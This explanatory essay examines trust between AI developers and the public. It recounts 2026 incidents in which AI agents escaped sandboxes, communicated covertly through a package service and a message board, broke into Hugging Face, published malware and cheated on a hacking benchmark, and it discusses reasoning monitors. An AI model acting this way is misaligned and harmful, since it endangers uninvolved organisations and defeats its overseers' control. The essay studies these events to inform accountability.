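# Trust between AI developers and the public in shared safety decisions

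## Who decides on AI safety, and who knows what

A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They are compute-rich developers, meaning that they have enough specialised chips to train these systems. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. The affected public is the people who would bear the consequences of a safety decision without taking part in making the system. This group is wider than chatbot users. If an AI agent breaks into a firm's servers, the firm and its customers are part of the affected public, even if none of them has ever opened an account with the developer.

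Developers currently make most safety decisions alone. In a shared safety decision, people outside the company have a recognised say in how it trains, tests, releases or restricts a system. The obvious decisions to share are whether to release a model, what level of risk is acceptable, and whether to slow development. Unequal information makes sharing them harder, because developers know relevant facts and take actions that outsiders cannot observe. Outsiders learned some of this information from a series of incidents in 2026.

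### The events of 2026

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to sell. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The models worked as agents, running code and using tools inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access and no way for agents to communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both limits through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran for installing software packages. They left each other notes in it and used it to send requests to the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' notes. OpenAI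 rebuilt the service and resumed testing.

One of the tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. By 8 July agents stuck on ExploitGym had set up a new message board, and soon they were looking for answers on other companies' computers. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, using login credentials they found exposed on the web and then previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day and disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that just a day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted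 to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three break-ins found among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own testing, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged. A fourth break-in, from January, was reported on 9 September after Anthropic's first search had missed it.

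Three days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had started to help build its own successors faster, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

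On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).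 Only the president signed on the public's behalf. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Three decisions

On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had proved more deceptive than its predecessor and had done worse in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke of "an extremely high bar" for models that the company ships, as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The bar may be high, but the Wall Street Journal did not say which two evaluations were involved, so readers cannot tell how far short the model fell, or how comfortably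 GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, had cleared the same bar. This decision was cautious, but a reckless one could look much the same from outside, because the company would still run its tests, apply its own standard and announce the result. Developers usually publish a "system card" with test results when they release a model, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that these cards can lack detail about how the testers got those results.

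The question of acceptable risk sits underneath every release. Suppose testers find that a model breaks out of its sandbox once in every ten thousand runs. A company that carries out 141,006 runs should then expect about fourteen break-outs. Is fourteen too many? That depends on who gets hurt and on what people get in return, and no amount of skill in machine learning will settle it. For now the developers settle it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, object that the companies building the models also decide "what counts as passing", whereas an aircraft maker or a drug company has to satisfy somebody else. (Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification bodies, so he has a remedy to promote. The complaint stands without it.)

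A less obvious example is from July, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to measure the most that its models could do. This makes sense as a way of measuring, but it also put Hugging Face at risk, and Hugging Face had no say in the test and didn't know it was happening. OpenAI could have made this choice without anyone there thinking of it as a decision about how much risk the public should bear. Companies probably settle many questions of acceptable risk this way, as a by-product of engineering choices.

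A company that slows down alone may fall behind. OpenAI still chose on its own to hold back some of its training after July, including its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Amodei wants something broader. He wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and sees a slowdown as giving people time to deliberate. Even if he is sincere, this leaves open who would set the pace, a question Karpf (2026) raised in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

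The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for the proposed slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The companies that would have had to slow down were therefore more supportive than the two governments whose agreement mattered most. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from public use. This would widen the information gap, since outsiders would not be able to see the strongest models.

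### What developers know

The public had never heard of the model that did most of the damage in July. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a "pre-release model", which suggested that the company planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI corrected this and said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. A system card would not have covered the model, because system cards come with releases.

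Developers also know what they trained a model on and how it behaved during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the July model, it found that agents had cheated in elaborate ways more and more often as the run went on, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating. An outsider could not learn this history by testing the finished model.

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report on internal incidents had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them, and the company had not yet managed to reach the third.

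Spending on safety is just as hard to see. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks, and OpenAI promises "significantly more" computing power for monitoring, but neither gives a number. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year per company. This is planned, not past, spending, and the public can't work out what share of each company's budget it represents without knowing the rest of the budget.

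Developers do not know everything, though. In July, OpenAI's incident leaders did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, and Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model did). For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as severe as the four already known. A developer's advantage over everyone else is often its ability to investigate, which it may not have used yet.

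### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Unequal information comes in two forms, which call for different remedies. A hidden fact is something already true that only one side knows. The existence and capabilities of OpenAI's internal research model were hidden facts until late July. A hidden action is something one side does, or fails to do, out of the other's sight. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in, and nobody outside the company could have known of this omission. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though that estimate concerns an improved system and benefits from hindsight.

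A single honest disclosure can deal with a hidden fact, but hidden actions are harder to deal with. If OpenAI shows an inspector in October that its monitors are running, the inspector still doesn't know whether they will be running in November, when a deadline may be close and monitoring may be slowing the work down. Either someone has to keep checking, or the company needs a reason to behave well when no one is checking.

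Anthropic's misconfigured test environment fits neither description at first. In April, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environment knew about the open connection, so neither was keeping it secret. Anthropic first knew more than others on 24 July, when it identified the three incidents. It began telling the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

### Why not publish everything?

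If the problem is that outsiders cannot see inside AI companies, the natural remedy is to show them everything. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, came close to saying this after the break-in: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company makes money from open sharing, but events partly support him. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and without that disclosure the April incident might still be unnoticed in a log.

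Some facts do help attackers, however. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, which other organisations also use. On 21 July OpenAI described the software only in general terms and said it had reported the flaw to the vendor. It named Artifactory a week later, and this delay protected other users without the need for permanent secrecy.

Victims also have an interest in how much a developer discloses. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, milder cases, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It did notify each agency and brief the White House, so the people best placed to act had been told more than the public.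 Ordinary readers have to take the company's word that the real-world impact was "minimal".

A full description of how a developer trained its best model would also save competitors months of work, including competitors who take less care. A company that slowed down would give up some of its lead, and publishing its methods would help rivals catch up faster. Commercial self-interest and concern for safety are both reasons not to publish, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which one is behind a refusal.

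When a test is public, a model with internet access can also read it and use what it finds to cheat. In July, some of the agents read the ExploitGym paper and its code on GitHub once they were online. The code made it easy to work out the answers without solving the tasks.

Security concerns justify much of the secrecy around AI development, but not all of it. Knowing the size of a company's safety budget, for example, probably wouldn't help a hacker. A company can cite security to withhold either a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one, and readers can't tell which it was without seeing the detail.

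### Three routes to trust

Anthropic has stated that it searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. People with no access to those transcripts could come to trust this statement, or a decision that rests on it, in three ways. They could check it against evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's word, for instance by having someone else repeat the search. They could rely on experts who know what a thorough search looks like; Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read transcripts and talk to its staff. They could also have a say through representatives, who may not be able to interpret a transcript but can decide, on behalf of the people who would bear the harm, whether four break-ins are too many.

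## What trust is and how it is measured

Suppose three people believe Anthropic when it reports that its search found no further serious break-ins. The first thinks the company is honest, the second thinks it would lose too many customers by lying, and the third expects an outside expert to repeat the search. In everyday English, all three trust Anthropic. But if the expert cancels, the third person loses their reason to believe the report, while the first does not.

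### Trust and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defined trust as reliance on another's good will. People who trust someone give that person an opportunity to harm them and are confident that they won't take it. People can also rely on someone without counting on their good will. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits, not on his concern for them.

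Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later philosophers for focusing on betrayal and overlooking the milder possibility of being let down. "Let down" describes many AI incidents better. For example, a firm that lost data because of Anthropic's misconfigured test could reasonably feel let down without thinking anyone had betrayed it.

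Good will is awkward to look for in a company, and trust may not require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will. A commitment to common decency may be enough, and a company could have something like that in its rules and how it enforces them.

Baier also observed that people usually trust somebody *with* something. Someone might trust OpenAI with their chat history but not with deciding how often a model may break out of its sandbox. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, because the parents entrusted the babysitter only with the child's care. Developers are arguably in a similar position when customers trust them to run a chatbot and the developers then decide how much risk strangers should bear.

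### Hardin's encapsulated interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin tried to explain trust without relying on good will. In Hardin's account, quoted by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. My interests are "encapsulated" in yours. This account fits business well, because a developer that wants to keep its customers has a reason to look after them, whether or not it feels good will toward them.

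The trouble is that much of the affected public has no relationship with the developer to continue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection, using the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, so Hardin would have to call him trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew his reason, and he can ignore their interest in not being objectified only because they don't know he is doing so. An AI developer could similarly manage every risk the public has heard of while neglecting one it hasn't. Hardin's encapsulated interest account is therefore weakest when one side knows much more than the other.

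### O'Neill's argument for well-placed trust

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the party someone might trust. A company is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone believes it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate contains a lot about trust but little about trustworthiness.

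1. Trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well. Bernard Madoff's investors had plenty of trust, and Madoff made off with their money.
2. Mistrust can be misplaced too. Parents who wrongly thought the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine more dangerous than measles put their own and other people's children at risk.
3. The amount of trust a party enjoys is poor evidence that it deserves any. If 50,000 people buy a brand of biscuit, they can still all be wrong about it.
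4. Nobody can produce trust directly, because the other side gives or withholds it. An institution can only be trustworthy and provide evidence that it is.
5. So the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy, and this requires evidence about particular claims and commitments.

In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concluded that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." O'Neill's standard is warranted trust, which rises and falls with the evidence that the trusted party is trustworthy. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to develop AI in a way that builds trust. By O'Neill's argument this is the wrong promise, because companies could build trust through good advertising without being trustworthy.

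The evidence also has to be usable. O'Neill points out that British institutions spent decades adding audits, targets and reports while polls generally recorded falling trust. One explanation is that non-experts could not use what the institutions published. A long system card might improve a developer's conduct without helping most readers judge the developer.

One objection to the last step of O'Neill's argument is that institutions often need trust before there is evidence that they deserve it. A new evaluator has no record, and it can't build one until a developer gives it access and readers take its first report seriously. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, discusses a shopkeeper who puts a convicted petty thief in charge of the till. The evidence is against doing this, but if everyone followed the evidence, the thief could never earn a better record. Simpson accepts that this kind of trust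 exists but concludes that trust should normally follow the evidence.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argued that people need trust precisely because guarantees are incomplete, so placing trust well does not require waiting for proof. The stakes also matter. A shopkeeper who gives the keys to the wrong person loses a day's takings and can take the keys back. A developer can give a new evaluator a small task first, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are on the internet.

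### A company that is safe only when watched

Imagine a developer that runs its safety monitors only while inspectors are in the building. Does the public have reason to trust it?

Baier would call this reliance. In Baier's example, someone has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers may keep buying there because they count on other people's fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust those people. Hardin's answer depends on what the developer fears. If it fears losing customers, it has encapsulated some of their interests, though only those that inspectors can see. If it fears a fine, no relationship is involved. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that Hardin's kind of trust is just knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* replies that Becker oversimplifies, but his description fits this case well.

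On O'Neill's account, the developer is trustworthy about running its monitors during an inspection but not afterwards. This is the most useful answer because the public can act on it, by relying on the developer only where inspectors can see what it does. But the public then has to trust the inspectors.

During an inspection, a developer that is safe only because it is being watched behaves exactly like one that would be safe anyway. Records from before anyone expected an inspection are better evidence of how a developer behaves when unwatched. OpenAI's records are mixed, because before July it monitored much of its training but not the hacking tests.

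### Opinion polls

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, by having them risk money on another party, and by modelling how often they check on that party. Surveys are the cheapest method. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing AI development would be good according to 55% of respondents and bad according to 13%. The share who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change small enough to be sampling error.

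For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. 3% answered "a lot", 21% "some", 29% "not so much" and 45% "none at all". In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies. Favourability is a looser notion than trust, since a person can dislike a company and still believe what it says. When YouGov asked Britons which rules should prevent rogue AI, 64% chose legal liability for damage, 61% stricter regulation of testing, 42% independent audits before deployment and 24% self-regulation. The British respondents could evidently pick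 several remedies from a list, while the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll judged a single proposal, so the 42% is hard to compare with Quinnipiac's 86%.

YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked about companies' ability to control their models and stop people using them to hack confidential data. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked for one overall rating. The first, narrower question is closer to what Baier and O'Neill mean by trust, because it specifies what the companies are being trusted to do.

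O'Neill doubts that polls reveal much about trust, because people who say they mistrust something often act otherwise. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found this pattern: half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries. But using a chatbot to draft a letter shows, at most, that someone trusts it to draft letters. O'Neill also concedes that behaviour is poor evidence of trust where people can't opt out, and nobody can opt out of living in a world where AI agents break into servers. Polls also can't show whether the 45% with no trust in AI leaders are right.

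### The trust game

Economists prefer to measure trust by watching people risk money. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe paired strangers anonymously and gave each of them $10. The sender could pass any part of the $10 to the receiver, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The receiver then chose how much to send back, and the game ended. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, so a sender who expected this would send nothing.

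Of 32 senders, 30 sent something. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so trusting cost the average sender 50 cents. The experimenters then showed these results to a new group of 28 pairs before they played. Those senders sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46, a profit of $1.10.

The amount sent measures trust only if senders hope for a return. James Cox tested this in *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (2004) with a version of the game in which the receiver could not send anything back. Senders still gave $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game, so much of what looks like trust may be generosity.

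The game also leaves out most of what makes AI developers hard to trust. Both players know the rules, the sums and the multiplier, and the sender finds out exactly what the receiver did. In a closer analogy, the receiver would report how much money arrived, and the sender would have no way to check. Everyone at risk in the game has also chosen to take that risk, which was not true of Hugging Face in July.

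### Trust as checking less often

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, object that the trust game confuses trust with the cooperative act that trust makes more likely. They define trust as checking less often when checks are costly, and build a mathematical model in which users and developers meet repeatedly. Developers are either safe, which costs extra, or unsafe, which risks a penalty. Users follow one of five strategies:

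- **Always adopt:** use the system every round and never check.
- **Never adopt:** stay away.
- **Tit-for-tat:** adopt at first, check every round, and continue only if the developer was safe last time.
- **Trust after a good record:** play tit-for-tat until the developer has been safe several times running, then adopt freely and check only occasionally.
- **Give up after a bad record:** play tit-for-tat until the developer has been unsafe several times running, then stay away and check only occasionally.

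In the standard settings, adoption is worth 4 to the developer and a safe system is worth 4 to the user. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and an unsafe system costs an adopting user 0.8. There are ten rounds, "several" means three, and "occasionally" means a quarter of the time. If a check costs 0.1 and the penalty is also 0.1, the formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| User's strategy | User, if developer is safe | User, if developer is unsafe | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
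|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.90 | −0.18 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Trust after a good record | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Give up after a bad record | 3.90 | −0.13 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns 3.90 when users never check, while a safe one earns 3.50. Safety becomes more profitable only if the penalty for being unsafe is larger than the cost of safety. When users do check, an unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and earns 0.39, so even a trivial penalty is enough. But once developers are safe, each user gets slightly more by no longer checking (4.00 rather than 3.90). If enough users stop checking, developers can again profit from being unsafe.

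Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe development and wide adoption coexist when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough for users to do it at least occasionally. The penalty makes that outcome stable, meaning that small departures from it die out, but doesn't guarantee that society reaches it. If unsafe AI harms its users on balance, a world where developers are unsafe and nobody adopts AI is also stable, whatever the penalty, so the outcome depends on where society starts. Low checking costs help society reach the safe outcome. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, and developers still became safe when checking costs were low. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles, and when it cost 1, adoption collapsed and developers stayed unsafe.

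Checking less is an imperfect measure of trust. In the model, users who have given up on a developer check just as rarely as users who have come to trust it. To tell the two groups apart, an observer would have to know whether they were still using the product.

The model's favorable results for checking also depend on the checks revealing the truth. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out unequal information, such as incidents that only some people can see. For shared safety decisions, a larger gap is that people who never adopt the technology are assigned a payoff of zero, so the model excludes any harm to them. The people at risk in July had no chance to adopt or refuse the AI model involved.

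### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Baier called trust "easily wounded and not at all easily healed". The psychologist Paul Slovic reported evidence for this in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and rate how strongly 45 invented news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They said bad news would lower their trust much more than good news would raise it. Slovic suggested that this is partly because accidents and lies are definite events, while years of safe operation rarely make the news, and partly because people who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds.

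One piece of good news that did have a substantial effect was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut down the plant. Students were rating a hypothetical board, so this is weak evidence about real ones, but it suggests that giving people power over a decision may build more trust than reassuring them about it.

Later studies narrowed the finding that bad news affects trust more than good news. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). Bad news again had more effect overall, but much of the difference seemed to come from people giving more weight to news that fitted their existing views, and most Britons opposed the technology. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry was larger for nuclear power than for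 the pharmaceutical industry, and larger for specific events than for general policies. AI developers tend to announce policies, while their failures are specific events, so some of their disadvantage may come from the kind of good news they offer.

These researchers all asked people how they would react to news, rather than tracking trust before and after a real event. The break-in at Hugging Face offers a rough test. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is weak evidence against a sudden collapse in trust, because the question was about AI in daily life, not the companies that make it.

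## Why a better-informed developer is hard to believe

Trust is warranted only as far as the evidence supports it, but a developer holds most of the evidence about its own models and usually gains when the public approves them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in the context of used cars, job applicants and warranties. One small example can illustrate several of their results.

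A developer has built a model that is safe with probability 0.8. The developer knows whether it is safe, while the public knows only the probability. If the public approves the model, it gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 90 if it isn't. If the public refuses, it gets 0. Approving on the probability alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 on average, so the public refuses. If the public believes the model is safe with probability *p*, approval is worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 90, which is zero or more only when *p* is at least 0.9.

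Refusing is sensible, but it means the public goes without the four models in five that are safe. If the public could identify those models, it would gain 8 per model on average. Developers with safe models lose too, because they can't release them. Both sides would be better off if a developer with a safe model could convince the public that it is safe.

The numbers are invented, and the example gives the public a power to refuse that it mostly lacks today.

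### A bare assurance

Suppose the developer announces that its model is safe. If the public believed this and approved, a developer with an unsafe model would make the same announcement, because it wants approval just as much. The public would then hear the announcement whether or not the model was safe, and would learn nothing from it. Its belief stays at 0.8, so it refuses. Honest developers are refused along with dishonest ones because both make the same announcement. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the everyday example of a job applicant telling an employer that they are a good employee.

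Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a sender can send without sacrificing anything and that the listener can't check. Such messages can still carry information when the two sides want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender will then reveal the truth roughly, but not exactly.

Suppose a model's danger can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants safeguards exactly as strong as the danger, and the developer wants them weaker by 0.1. Each side minds a large miss much more than a small one. If the public believed exact reports, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4, so exact reports aren't credible. But the developer can credibly use two words, "low" for anything below 0.7 and "high" for anything above. The public responds with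 the middle of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so no developer gains by using the wrong word. If the disagreement shrinks to 0.05, the developer can credibly use three words. If it grows to 0.25, the developer can't credibly use even two, and the public learns nothing.

How believable a developer is depends on how far its interests differ from the public's. In the approval example they differ completely, because every developer wants approval whatever the facts. Real developers don't always want approval. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor safety results, which a company that wanted to release it regardless of safety would not have done. If a developer would lose more from an accident than it would earn from the release, it doesn't want approval for an unsafe model, and its assurance becomes believable.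 But the public would need to know how much the developer fears an accident, and the developer knows that better than the public does.

A penalty for lying can also help make a developer's safety claims credible. Say approval is worth 50 to the developer and a regulator catches half of all false safety claims. A fine above 100 then makes lying unprofitable, so the claim becomes credible. Smaller penalties lead to exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders who can lie but are penalised for it, and finds that nearly all of them claim to be somewhat better than they are. Listeners can discount moderate claims accordingly. The highest claims are harder to interpret, because senders of differing quality all make them.

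### A test that the developer designs

A developer could offer a test result instead of its word. Suppose it can choose any test, but must describe the test honestly, run it once and publish the result. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that the public may still gain little from this.

The developer's best test passes every safe model and 4/9 of the unsafe ones. Out of 90 models, 72 are safe and 18 are unsafe. The test passes all 72 safe models and 8 of the unsafe ones, so 72 of the 80 models that pass are safe. That is exactly 0.9, just enough for the public to approve. (At 0.9 the public is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it then approves. A test that let through 7 unsafe models instead of 8 would give it a definite reason to.)

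| Test | Unsafe models passed, of 18 | Models approved, of 90 | Chance that a passed model is safe | Public's average gain per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No test | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Passes half of unsafe models | 9 | 0 | 88.9% | 0 |
| Developer's best test | 8 | 80 | 90% | 0 |
| Twice as strict | 4 | 76 | 94.7% | 4 |
| Perfect test | 0 | 72 | 100% | 8 |

The developer has gone from no approvals to 80 out of 90, which is more than the number of safe models. The public has gained nothing on average, because the 720 it gains from the safe models equals the 720 it loses from the 8 unsafe ones it approves. Nobody lied. The public knew exactly how lenient the test was and was right to approve each model that passed. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and gets a rational judge to convict 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

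A perfect, independently run test would give the public the full 8. The developer would keep 72 of its 80 approvals, compared with none if it offered only a bare assurance. A developer therefore has good reason to accept independent testing if the alternative is refusal, but much less if it can write the test itself. Control of real tests is discussed later, along with the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies.

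All this assumes the developer is bound to the test before it knows the result. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) describes this power to commit as the main difference between designing a test and cheap talk. Without it, the developer's scheme fails. Suppose the developer can secretly run the test twice, with independent results, and publish the better one. An unsafe model then passes at least once with probability 1 − (5/9)², or about 69%. The chance that a model that passed is safe drops to 85%, so the public refuses.

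If the public knew that every developer ran the test exactly twice, a developer could compensate by making each run stricter, so that it passes about a quarter of unsafe models instead of 4/9. The damage comes from the public not knowing the number of runs. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test, can privately run more, and reveals only the results it likes. If the public is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and if picking results would help the sender, the sender can't do as well as under full commitment. Suspicion about hidden runs therefore hurts developers that ran the test once and published what they found. They would benefit from having an outsider count the runs.

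### Can the public learn from silence?

Now suppose the developer has proof that it can show or withhold but can't forge. A developer with a safe model will show its proof and get approval, so the public can infer that a silent developer has an unsafe model and refuse approval. The public gets its full 8 without having to force disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling.

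When developers fall into more than two grades of quality, the best disclose first so that nobody takes them for average. This lowers the average quality of those who are still silent, so the next best disclose as well, until only the worst have any reason to keep quiet.

A developer can get around this argument by telling the truth vaguely. Suppose all 72 safe models and 8 of the 18 unsafe ones passed at least 95 of 100 internal checks, and their developers can prove it. If each of these developers proves that and nothing more, the public's belief that such a model is safe is again exactly 0.9. A developer with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing it, because it already has approval. The result is the same as with the developer's own lenient test. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows when a sender who can only withhold facts does as well as one who designs the test. The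 public can prevent this by accepting nothing short of the full record, as long as everyone knows that a full record exists.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is ambiguous when the listener can't tell whether the speaker has any evidence. This ambiguity can lead the public to approve models it would later regret approving. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 models are safe, and that the public would approve a model knowing only that it has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose also that a fifth of developers, whether their models are safe or unsafe, have conclusive evidence of it. The 190 developers who can prove that their models are safe do so. The other 810 stay silent, and 760 of them have safe models. That is 94%, which is still high enough for the public to approve all the silent developers' models, including ten that their developers have proof are unsafe.

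If three fifths of developers had conclusive evidence, only 380 of the 430 silent ones (88%) would have safe models, and the public would refuse all 430. Once a little over half of developers have evidence, the public stops approving silent developers, which blocks those with unsafe models but also those with safe models and no proof.

This gives a developer that suspects a test would go badly a reason to skip it, since it can then truthfully say that it has no evidence. Anthropic found its April break-ins in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Until then, it could have honestly said that it knew of none. A rule requiring every developer to run a particular test by a particular date would make silence informative again, because having no result would no longer be an innocent explanation.

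The argument also depends on listeners being suspicious enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

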